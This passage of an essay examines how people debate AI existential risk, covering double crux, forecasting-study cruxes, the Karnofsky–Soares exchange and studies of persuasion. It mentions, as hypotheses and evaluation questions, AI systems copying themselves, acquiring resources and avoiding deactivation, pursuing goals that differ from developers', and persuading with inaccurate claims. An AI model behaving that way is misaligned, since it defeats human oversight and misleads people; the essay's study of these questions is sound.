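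In the third step, Ana and Ben each write down their cruxes before hearing the other's. Ana writes that training often leaves AI systems with aims nobody intended, and that a clever system would hide such aims during safety tests. Ben writes that the tests would expose those aims, and that a program on a company's servers couldn't survive a determined attempt to switch it off. Both lists mention testing, so they try out the claim that a system with hidden aims would pass its tests.

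Next, each of them imagines being wrong about this and checks whether their answer would change. Ana imagines tests that never miss a hidden aim, and finds she would stop worrying about this company. Ben imagines tests that miss everything, and finds he still isn't worried, because the company could shut the AI down. The claim about testing is therefore a crux for Ana but not for Ben.

The last step is to repeat the process. Ben's other reason suggests a better claim, that the system could copy itself to outside computers, pay for them, and keep running while people tried to shut it down. Ben doesn't believe this, but he says he would change his answer if it were true. Ana believes it, and she admits that if it were false, the company could always regain control. They now have a double crux, and researchers can test parts of it on real systems.

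In Sabien's handbook version of *Double Crux*, this already counts as winning, because Ana and Ben agree on what would follow if the claim were true and if it were false. But they have only agreed about one company losing control of one system. Ben may have other reasons to doubt that this would lead to extinction, so his 0.1% estimate might barely change.

### Beliefs that rest on many small considerations

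The main objection to double crux is that many beliefs have no crux. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about eight separate considerations, such as how fast AI will improve and how careful companies will be, and each one makes Ana's odds of catastrophe twice as high as Ben's. Together they make her odds 2⁸, or 256, times as high. If Ben is at 0.1%, Ana is at about 20%. But if Ben fully persuades Ana on one of the eight, she only falls to about 11%, and if Ana fully persuades Ben on one, he only rises to 0.2%. Each can truthfully say that no single point would change their mind.

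If someone presses them for a crux anyway, they may name whichever consideration is easiest to put into words. They could then spend an evening settling it and find that neither of them has changed their mind much.

Sabien allows for this case, writing that if each person has "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient", they should say so and proceed in whatever way seems best. In the example, losing five of the eight arguments would take Ana from about 20% to 0.8%, so the disagreement can still be resolved. But that takes five investigations instead of one, and the early ones will look like failures. Ana and Ben also need to know how much each consideration matters, because they can no longer treat a claim as simply a crux or not.

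Readers of the handbook version raised two other problems. One reader had watched people use the method to discuss something like whether a surgeon was cutting a patient correctly, although none of them knew any medicine. They searched their own beliefs for a testable claim when they should have opened a textbook. Two people who don't know how companies train and test AI systems could make the same mistake. The other reader pointed out that people often adopt a view because they trust the community that holds it. Such people may have no reasons of their own for a partner to examine.

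### Is there evidence that double crux works?

There is little direct evidence that the method works. Sabien says in the handbook that it "has yet to receive formal study" and is based on informal theories and some preliminary success. He reports that even clumsy attempts at it seem to help, but this is an instructor's impression of his own method, formed largely among people who chose to come to a workshop. The handbook cites psychological research in which people were more open to unwelcome information when they thought success meant being objective than when they thought it meant defending their position. This supports the attitude CFAR tries to teach, but it isn't evidence that searching for cruxes works.

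The 2023 study comes closest to a large trial. The participants looked for cruxes in their video calls and on the forum, and they and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. This shows that people who disagree about AI risk can cooperate in such a search, but the two groups hardly converged, so the study doesn't show that the search changes minds. It also had no comparison group assigned to ordinary discussion, so it can't show whether double crux works better or worse.

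### Value of information

Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures to compare cruxes. One is value of information, which is how far a person expects their credence to move when they learn the answer to a question. It depends on how much each answer would move their credence and how likely they think each answer is.

Rosenberg and colleagues reserve the word "crux" for questions that matter in expectation, which differs from everyday use. They use "red flag" for an event that would change a forecast substantially but is unlikely to happen. For example, the skeptics said they would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if, by 2030, AI caused one disaster that killed 10,000 people or did $1 billion of damage, followed by another ten times as bad. But they gave this only about a 0.2% chance, so they expected to learn very little from waiting to see whether it happened.

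If *p* is a person's credence in catastrophe now and *q* is their credence after learning the answer, the study measures the size of the change as

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The value of information is the average of this quantity over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. It equals the improvement they expect in their logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability their forecast gave to what happened.

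Someone who is almost certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe has little left to learn, so their value of information is always small. To compare people with different levels of certainty, Rosenberg and colleagues also express it as a percentage of the maximum, which is what the person would gain from being told the answer.

They illustrate their results with two people. A concerned person whose credence is 25% gives some crux a 20% chance of happening. They will move to 6.2% if it happens and to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these figures have to average out to the original credence (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%). A skeptic at 1% also has a crux with a 20% chance, and would move to 3.37% if it happened or 0.41% if it didn't.

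The concerned person expects to move by about 7.5 percentage points in one direction or the other, and the skeptic by about 0.9. But the skeptic's crux is more informative as a share of what an oracle could tell them, at nearly 10% compared with about 5% for the concerned person's. At least half the participants in each group had a question about as informative as this or more so.

### Why a shared crux may not bring people together

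Two people can both learn a lot from the same answer without coming any closer to agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated the value of discrimination, which is how much learning the answer should narrow their disagreement, on average. Suppose the concerned person and the skeptic in the example had the same crux in mind.

| | Chance | Concerned | Skeptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
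| Before they know | | 25% | 1% | 24 |
| The crux happens | 20% | 6.2% | 3.37% | 2.83 |
| The crux doesn't happen | 80% | 29.7% | 0.41% | 29.29 |

If the crux happens, they almost agree, with a gap of 2.83 points. If it doesn't, which both think is more likely, the gap grows to 29.29 points. The expected gap is 0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29, or 24 points, the same as at the start.

A crux that both people consider equally likely can't be expected to narrow the gap between them, whatever the numbers. People who reason consistently can't expect their own credence to rise or fall on average, because they would already have adjusted it. If both give the crux the same probability, their average future credences are therefore still 25% and 1%. As long as the concerned person remains the more worried of the two whichever answer they get, the average gap is the difference between these averages, which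 is still 24 points. If one answer would reverse their order, the average gap would be larger.

A crux can narrow a disagreement only if the two people disagree about whether it will happen. Rosenberg and colleagues give a nearly perfect example. One person puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and another at 40%. Both say they would go to 90% if AI caused enormous economic growth by 2030, and to less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely such growth is, which the first person puts at 1% and the second at 44%. Whatever happens, they will end up within a percentage point of each other. A claim that would move both people isn't a double crux unless they also disagree about the claim itself, which is the first of Sabien's three conditions.

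The study also uses a logarithmic scale for the value of discrimination. Its measure of disagreement amounts to the gap between two people's credences multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between their odds. It weights the crux's two possible outcomes using the geometric mean of the two people's odds for the crux. The shared crux in the table would increase the disagreement by about 30%, because in the more likely case the ratio between their odds grows from 33 to about 103.

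### The best shared crux in the 2023 study

From the 250 ideas, the researchers selected 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and four for forecasts that took about an hour. The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The study compared every skeptic with every concerned participant, for a total of 121 pairs. One of two versions of this question was the best crux for 49 pairs, and no other question was the best for more than seven.

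The report works through the figures for one typical pair, a skeptic it calls Blake and a concerned participant it calls Yael.

| | Yael | Blake | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| Chance of such a finding | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Credence if evaluators find these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | about 30 |
| Credence if they don't | 19.4% | 0.196% | about 19 |

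Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48 on average, a reduction of 5.35%. They calculate that percentage on a logarithmic scale and then apply it to the original gap. A plain average of the two possible gaps is about 21.7 points. The gap narrows only because Yael gives the finding a 31.5% chance and Blake gives it 15%. If they had considered it equally likely, the expected gap in percentage points would have remained 22.7.

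If evaluators found the abilities, Yael and Blake would both become more worried, and the gap between them would grow. It would shrink only if 2030 passed without such a finding, because Yael would become less worried while Blake hardly changed. The median skeptic would react much more strongly than Blake, raising their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance of the finding.

Some concerned participants said such a finding would reassure them, because it would mean evaluators had caught the danger in time. If the same finding alarms a skeptic, their views will move closer together, but for opposite reasons. Others in the concerned group thought it would also mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner, and couldn't tell which effect was larger.

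### Which other questions mattered?

The table below shows the median answers to six of the questions. The medians in a row may come from different people, so they needn't average out.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
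| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least a 5% chance | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
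| The US economy has grown by at least 4% a year on average since 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each group's most informative question was about its own peers, alignment researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the skeptics. The other top questions differed more. The concerned group's were about war between major powers, METR's evaluations, and progress on the theory of alignment. The skeptics' were about whether technologies that could kill everyone were on the way, and whether AI had interfered in an election or developers had shut down an expensive system because it sought power. Investigating one group's main uncertainties would therefore often not change the other group's views.

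The importance of peers supports the reader who said that people often rely on a community's judgment. If a skeptic's best crux is what other superforecasters will think, the skeptic hasn't yet found the claim about AI that the disagreement depends on. The next question is what would change the other superforecasters' minds, and if they are also waiting for each other, the answer will again be what other superforecasters think.

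This kind of crux can also push the groups apart. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, gave a 20% chance that the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Riley would go to 15% if they did and 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic who put the risk at 0.0000001%, gave a 1% chance that they would and wouldn't change her estimate either way. Both think the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, so the most likely result is that Riley becomes more worried and Claire doesn't. The expected gap between them grows from 30 points to about 33.

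Economic effects, which people often discuss in connection with AI risk, were weak cruxes. The median participant in each group would learn nothing about AI risk from whether US growth averaged 4%. More than half of each group saw no clear connection between the two, and some pointed out that the economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. Whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was very informative for the concerned group, but the answer would widen the median pair's disagreement.

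Five other questions had no value for the median participant in either group. One was whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deployment. Another was whether researchers would publish at least four examples of AI systems pursuing goals such as acquiring resources, even though both groups considered this kind of behavior important. Some participants thought researchers could easily produce such examples, and one complained that the answer would depend entirely on who was judging. So a question about the right subject can still be a poor crux because of its wording.

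The groups also disagreed about how much the skeptics would learn from the METR question. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the skeptics' value of information using the concerned group's probabilities of a positive finding, the median was about 120 times higher than with the skeptics' own probabilities. The concerned group expected the result to surprise the skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people could bet on differences like this.

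### How reliable are these rankings?

With 11 people in each group, chance could easily have affected the questions' ranking. When the researchers repeatedly resampled participants' answers, only a few questions reliably kept their rank, including, for the concerned group, the one about alignment researchers. The figures also depend on how long people thought. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that METR's evaluations would produce a positive finding. In the hour-long version, which had slightly different wording, the median was 25%.

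Another weakness is that participants never said what they would believe if an event didn't happen. The researchers worked this out from their overall credence, their probability for the event, and their credence if it did happen. This assumes that participants' answers were consistent, which is doubtful for forecasts made in ten minutes.

It is also hard to say whether narrowing a gap by 5% is disappointing, because Rosenberg and colleagues knew of no other study that had used these measures on a live debate. If the disagreement consists of many small ones, like Ana and Ben's eight, no single question is likely to narrow the gap much. But the figures could also be low because events before 2030 reveal little about 2100, or because the participants missed a better question.

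### Holden Karnofsky and Nate Soares

Two people can also look for the source of their disagreement without calculating anything. In late 2022, Holden Karnofsky showed drafts of a new series on AI risk to MIRI's Nate Soares, who told him they left out one of the key difficulties in making AI safe. To understand what Soares meant, Karnofsky discussed it with him at length in writing. Karnofsky then wrote a summary, which they revised until both were reasonably happy with how it described the difficulty and their disagreement. He published it in 2023 as *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*.

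Soares and Karnofsky disagreed about a plan to train an AI to do alignment research that could help make more powerful systems safe. Soares thought that training an AI to do research good enough to matter would, by default, almost certainly make it dangerous. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely.

One commenter on Karnofsky's post explained the reasoning behind Soares's view. When an approach fails, a good researcher asks why they wanted it to work and how else they could get what they want. Suppose developers train an AI to think like this and ask it to work out how AI systems can be made to accept correction. If it finds that this is impossible in the form they had in mind, it will look for another way to achieve its goals. But training may have given it only a rough approximation of the goals its developers intended. The loopholes it finds are then especially likely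 to be where its goals differ from theirs.

The commenter on Karnofsky's post agreed with Soares that the training process it described was "pretty doomed", but gave this argument much less weight. The commenter attributed this to different views of how research works. In the commenter's account, Soares thinks progress depends mainly on noticing that a theory is wrong and letting go of it. The commenter thought the slow part was finding useful, correct ideas among a vast number of possibilities, and that replacing the wrong parts of a theory was relatively quick after that. If the commenter is right, an AI might do valuable research while relying less on the habit that worries Soares.

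The commenter and Soares's disagreement about the danger of AI had become partly a disagreement about how people make discoveries. That is still a hard question, but the history of science provides evidence about it and experiments in which AI systems do research can too, whereas there is no comparable record of civilizations that built superintelligent machines.

Karnofsky and Soares still disagreed after the exchange, but they had a description of their disagreement that both accepted, which Barnett and Yudkowsky never achieved in their dispute about GPT-4. Karnofsky marked whose view each part of his summary represented, and included possible cruxes and research ideas that might help resolve them. Other people could also use the summary to work out where they stood, as the commenter did. One reader called the post possibly the best public example of a double crux, although Karnofsky never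 mentioned the method.

But the question they found mattered more to Soares than to Karnofsky's essay. In *Truth and Advantage*, his original notes on Karnofsky's draft, Soares reports that Karnofsky considered the issues they discussed "kinda orthogonal" to his point, and that they hardly appeared in the final version. A narrower disagreement also isn't necessarily a crux for the larger one. Soares could be wrong about AI researchers and still expect a catastrophe for other reasons. To find out how much depends on this question, he and Karnofsky would each have to estimate how likely such training is to produce a dangerous AI, and how likely catastrophe would be if it did and if it didn't.

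## Which audiences do arguments about AI risk move?

Soares had more success with an audience at Harvard than with Karnofsky. He gave a talk there on March 11, 2026, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and the audience's average estimate of the risk went up. People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most, and nobody who claimed to be an expert became more worried. This fits Soares's opinion that arguments persuade bystanders, not opponents. It would also help explain why the forecasters in FRI's studies, who had already heard most of the arguments, changed their estimates so little.

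### An evening at Harvard

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models are better able to interpret human values because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes. Before and after the event, people could fill in an anonymous survey on how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. They answered by choosing one of seven probability ranges.

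*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports on an event that about 180 people attended. Eighty-nine of them answered the survey both before and after the event. Their mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with each answer counted as the midpoint of its range. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one, and 54 stayed in the same range.

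| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Nine of the 15 people who knew a little changed their answer, and all nine went up. If moves in either direction were equally likely, this would happen once in 512 times, so chance is a poor explanation. Two of the ten self-described experts changed their answer, and both went down. That would happen one time in four, so the experts' shift could easily be chance.

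The main rival explanation for the newcomers' answers is social pressure, not chance. They had just spent an hour listening to a man who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and some may have felt awkward about choosing a low number. That would also push answers up, so the 1-in-512 figure isn't evidence against it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and point out that anonymity reduces it. Kelman's solution was to ask people again later in a different setting, which the Harvard survey didn't do.

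The study had no control group. An hour with LeCun might have lowered the newcomers' estimates by as much as they rose, which would suggest that newcomers follow whoever they hear. Their confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than anyone else's. Kestin and Soares found that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident, and they take this as a sign of real updating. But people who had heard a good case for one side, and not yet heard its best critics, would show the same pattern.

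Even the sorting by familiarity is a little unreliable, because attendees reported their familiarity only after the event. Those shaken by the talk might have remembered knowing less than they did, and those bored by it might have overestimated how much they already knew.

The audience was unusual. The median attendee chose the 40–60% range before Soares spoke, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023, and 93% of attendees already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the results from the 89 who remained would overstate how persuasive the talk was. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book it promoted and the analysis. He and Kestin list many of these weaknesses, but an independent researcher should repeat the experiment.

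The shift was modest. Going from 50.5% to 56.9% means treating the evening as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. But anyone who had read the book's title could have predicted that estimates would rise, which means that people either arrived with estimates that were too low or gave an advocate's case too much weight. The first is quite possible for someone who had never thought about the argument. Experts who had already taken it into account had no reason to count it again when a good speaker repeated it.

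### Do skeptics lack information?

If people unfamiliar with the arguments are the easiest to move, skeptical AI researchers might become worried once they read the case for concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests that this may be true of some of them. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the AI conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics. Roughly one in ten worked on AI safety, and most of these came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

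The participants rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks were overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control. Truong and colleagues had found a similar division among podcast guests. But the clusters are only tendencies, because 43% of all participants agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, which means at least a fifth agreed with both.

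Field also asked participants how well they knew some technical terms. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 58% were as unfamiliar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people). Those who knew the terms were less skeptical of AI risk. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others, though that 15% is only about four of roughly 25 people. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for about 5% of the differences in the other.

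From this, Field infers that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises. The correlation doesn't show that, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it and would know more of the vocabulary even if reading changed no one's mind. Safety researchers are the extreme case. They need the vocabulary for their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were worried. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks were overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for the academics. In a sample of 111, a handful of such people could account for much of a weak correlation.

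A skeptic could use the same reasoning to conclude that people worry about AI because they don't know enough about how it works. The evidence would be about as good, since Field found that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts. The 2023 study also provides a direct counterexample to the original reasoning, because skeptics read the case for concern and could summarize it, yet their estimates stayed near 0.1%.

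Field's survey included a better test, an experiment that randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. In one, Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, explained why researchers worry about AI with the wrong goals. Another was Bill Joy's warning about the dangers of new technologies in general, and a third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, mentioned neither superhuman AI nor existential risk and served as the baseline. Afterwards, participants rated the nine statements again. Their ratings had shifted slightly toward concern, but Field found no statistically significant effect. Readers liked Russell's piece best, but it didn't change their views significantly more than the others did.

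Field thinks this may be because the two worldviews are robust and people get defensive about them. Another possible explanation is that the experiment was small. Only 87 people continued past the readings, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, comparing only the final answers would have reliably detected only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Field compared each person's answers before and after the reading, which is more sensitive but could still have missed a modest shift. A larger shift would be surprising, since a reading of less than five minutes contains little evidence for someone who has worked on AI for years.

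The written comments suggest another reason the readings achieved so little. One participant complained about naive extrapolation from a graph, writing that by the same logic transistors would eventually shrink below the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom. This person had rejected a way of reasoning, so a second essay that used the same reasoning would probably have done no better.

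### Interviews with AI researchers in 2022

In conversation, a person can respond to objections like that one. In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates talked to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates presented arguments that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and would have an incentive to avoid being shut off, then discussed the researchers' replies. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which covers 11 such interviews, Gates recruited people by cold email and paid them, so unlike the Harvard audience, they had not sought out the subject.

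*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reports a follow-up five or six months after the interviews. Of the 86 researchers Gates contacted again, 82 replied, and 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. Oddly, none of that 15% had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on AI alignment.

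These are impressive figures for an hour's conversation, but the question about beliefs allowed only a yes or a no. A researcher could truthfully say yes after coming to find the arguments weaker, or after moving from 1% to 1.1%. The person who asked the question had also interviewed and paid the researchers, which may have encouraged polite answers.

At the end of some interviews, Gates asked whether the researcher had changed their mind about anything. Of the 58 people asked, 24 said yes, though Gates thinks the choice of whom to ask inflated that share. Those who said yes were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect months later (correlation 0.49). This is some evidence that people who say they've changed their minds aren't just being agreeable, although an agreeable person might say yes both times.

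People who had already heard of AI safety were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments, as in Field's survey. People who hadn't heard of it were perhaps more likely to report a lasting effect, which resembles the pattern at Harvard. These findings are compatible, because people who heard the arguments years ago may have been convinced then, or may have come across them because they were already sympathetic. Either way, there is less for another conversation to change. But Gates considers the second finding uncertain and concludes that almost nothing known about a researcher beforehand could predict whether a conversation would affect them.

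A companion study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate eight introductions to AI safety by how much they liked them, agreed with them and learned from them. *More is Different for AI*, a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, came first, and a talk by Carlsmith on power-seeking AI came last. The study concludes that these researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field. In their comments, they said they disliked philosophical approaches and wanted empirical evidence, much like the skeptics in the 2023 study.

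The ratings don't show which text would change a researcher's mind. One commenter noticed that some of the best-liked pieces were less insistent about existential risk, so readers may have liked them because there was less to disagree with. Everyone also read the texts in the same order and knew who had written them. Another commenter worried that the study assumed the arguments were correct and needed only better framing, and thought it would be worth finding out why knowledgeable researchers had different priorities.

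### What the Munk Debate vote can show

Public debates test arguments on a live audience that hears both sides. On June 22, 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates held one on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Support for the motion fell from 67% of the audience before the debate to 64% afterwards, with the rest opposed. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists the skeptics as the winners because a side wins by gaining votes, though most voters still disagreed with them.

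Munk Debates (2023) also posted a news summary saying that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but three points was the net change in the vote. In an audience of 100, the totals would be the same if only three supporters had switched sides, or if 36 supporters had become opponents and all 33 opponents had become supporters. The number of people who changed their vote could have been anywhere from 3 to 69.

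The debate may even have changed no one's mind, because different people may have voted the second time. The voting system failed at the end of the debate, so the organizers collected the final votes by email. If half of the motion's opponents replied but only 44% of its supporters did, the result would have gone from 67–33 to 64–36 without anyone switching sides. Karl von Wendt, who discusses the failure in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), reports that the video showed a provisional result of 61% to 39%, and that a show of hands among the people seated behind the stage looked almost like a tie.

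We also can't infer much about the audience's credences from the vote, because the motion didn't specify a probability. Someone who put the risk at 1% might have considered that enough for a "threat" and voted with Tegmark. That person could have moved between 1% and 20% in either direction without changing their vote. LeCun and Mitchell also gave the audience different reasons to vote no. LeCun expected superhuman AI and thought people would keep it under control, while Mitchell thought it wouldn't exist in the foreseeable future.

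Before the debate, 92% of the audience said they were prepared to change their minds. Von Wendt, who said he was heavily biased toward Bengio and Tegmark, had expected them to win easily. He suggested afterwards that everybody already knew Mitchell's points, whereas the case for concern takes time to explain. One commenter preferred the skeptics' arguments but reported moving toward Bengio, mostly because the skeptics had made only points that the commenter already knew and agreed with. A careful listener should respond this way, but a vote on who argued better would not have recorded the change.

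To learn more from a vote, organizers would have to ask the same people before and after the debate, ask for probabilities, and ask again a month later. They would then know how far the debate had moved that audience, but not which side was right.

### Headlines and campaign messages

Mitchell argued at the Munk Debate that attention to existential risk distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as biased decisions, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about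 present harms, which still worried them much more.

Hoes and Gilardi ran an experiment with comparison groups, so they can attribute the increase to the headlines, while Kestin and Soares can't do the same with the Harvard talk. The experiment's result also counts against Mitchell's claim as it applies to individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that stories about existential risk might still affect which problems institutions fund or regulate, and no survey of readers could detect that effect. But headlines contain almost no argument, so readers who became more concerned may have been responding to the reminder that such a danger exists.

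Concern about catastrophe may not lead people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement, partly because people are reluctant to think about death and have difficulty imagining exponential growth. Drawing on message tests with 1,063 respondents, they argue that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

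Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for a campaign organization or a communications agency, study how to mobilize the public. For that purpose, it may not matter which danger people have in mind. But someone who becomes more worried about AI after reading about unemployment may not have changed their mind about how likely an existential catastrophe is. If a survey's only question is "how concerned are you about AI?", that person's added worry would count as a success for the argument that AI risk is high.

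### Arguments fitted to one person

Headlines and talks give everyone the same message, whereas a conversation can address a person's own reasons. The psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this on conspiracy theories rather than AI risk in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. GPT-4 then argued against the theory over three rounds, replying to that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. People who had chatted with the model about something unrelated showed no comparable drop. The effect was just as large two months later, and it occurred even in people for whom the belief was important.

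This effect is much larger and better documented than any in the research on AI risk, and it weakens the idea that argument can't persuade committed people. But the comparison was with an irrelevant chat, not a generic rebuttal of the same theory, so it can't show how much of the effect came from fitting the reply to the person and how much came from the facts themselves.

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments on political issues with almost 77,000 people. Tailoring a model's arguments with information about the person added very little to their persuasiveness. Training and prompting the model to be persuasive added much more, mainly because it then made more factual claims. Somewhat more than a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

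It isn't clear how much of this would apply to AI risk. Someone who believes the moon landing was faked usually makes claims that a well-informed opponent can check and refute, such as that a flag couldn't wave in a vacuum. Ben's 0.1% estimate rests partly on similar claims about what current systems can do, and a model could correct any that are wrong. But it also rests on how he weighs historical comparisons and long arguments, which no fact would settle. A model might also have trouble finding anything Ben hasn't heard. Even so, a conversation that began with his own reasons would at least avoid spending an hour on points that don't matter to him.

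None of this research shows that the more persuasive side is right. In the conspiracy study, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims as true, but in the political experiments, the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A model can change minds with true or false claims, and listeners often can't tell which they are hearing.

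Suppose a system could convince 60% of listeners that AI catastrophe is likely, whether or not that were true. Its success would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so Ana couldn't cite the number of people it had convinced as evidence for her view. If it could convince only 40% when the claim was false, the ratio would be 1.5, and each listener after the first would add little evidence because they had all heard the same case. If an hour with a chatbot that argues for concern raises Ben's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 5%, he can do a rough check by asking it to argue the opposite just as hard. If his estimate falls straight back to 0.1%, he should look up the claims on both sides that moved him.

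## What has changed the minds of people who had taken a side?

A few people who took a public position on AI risk later gave it up and explained why. Their accounts cover years, and some of them had to admit a mistake to the people who had warned them. They may have changed their minds because of an argument, people they trusted, new evidence about AI, or a change in their own circumstances, such as a new job or a new circle of friends. Usually there was more than one cause.

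### Holden Karnofsky and the missing experts

A decade before his exchange with Soares, Karnofsky was one of MIRI's best-informed critics. He had co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and people kept asking him about MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. In 2012, he published a long post on why GiveWell would not recommend the institute.

Karnofsky had three main objections. First, MIRI hoped that somebody would work out how to give a superintelligent AI goals that match what humans want, but he thought that if people launched such an AI, there was a more than 90% chance that it would turn out as badly as one nobody had tried to make safe. One small mistake would be enough, and they couldn't experiment first. Second, he thought MIRI ignored a safer design, which was to build AI as a tool instead of an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes, displays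 the best one and leaves the decision to the driver. An agent would carry out the highest-scoring action itself. He saw no reason why very advanced AI couldn't be a tool too. Third, he expected specialized AI to change the world so much before general AI arrived that MIRI's theories would no longer apply. If MIRI's work had any effect on the risk of extinction, he expected it to increase that risk.

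He rejected MIRI's argument and MIRI as a charity, but he took the subject seriously. In a blog post two years earlier for GiveWell (2010), he had written that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion.

The 2012 post ends with a list of things that might change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies that MIRI had officially approved. He would also reconsider if MIRI won more impressive endorsements or achieved more. His view would shift somewhat if two of MIRI's supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, explicitly agreed with its arguments.

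By early 2015, Karnofsky had come to believe that the danger of AI with the wrong goals was real, and in 2016 he called work on it an outstanding opportunity for philanthropists. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes how his view changed. In 2012, he had assumed that a subject so important must have experts somewhere. Since no such experts endorsed MIRI, he inferred that they had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them. Giving up that assumption did more to change his mind than any reply to his three objections.

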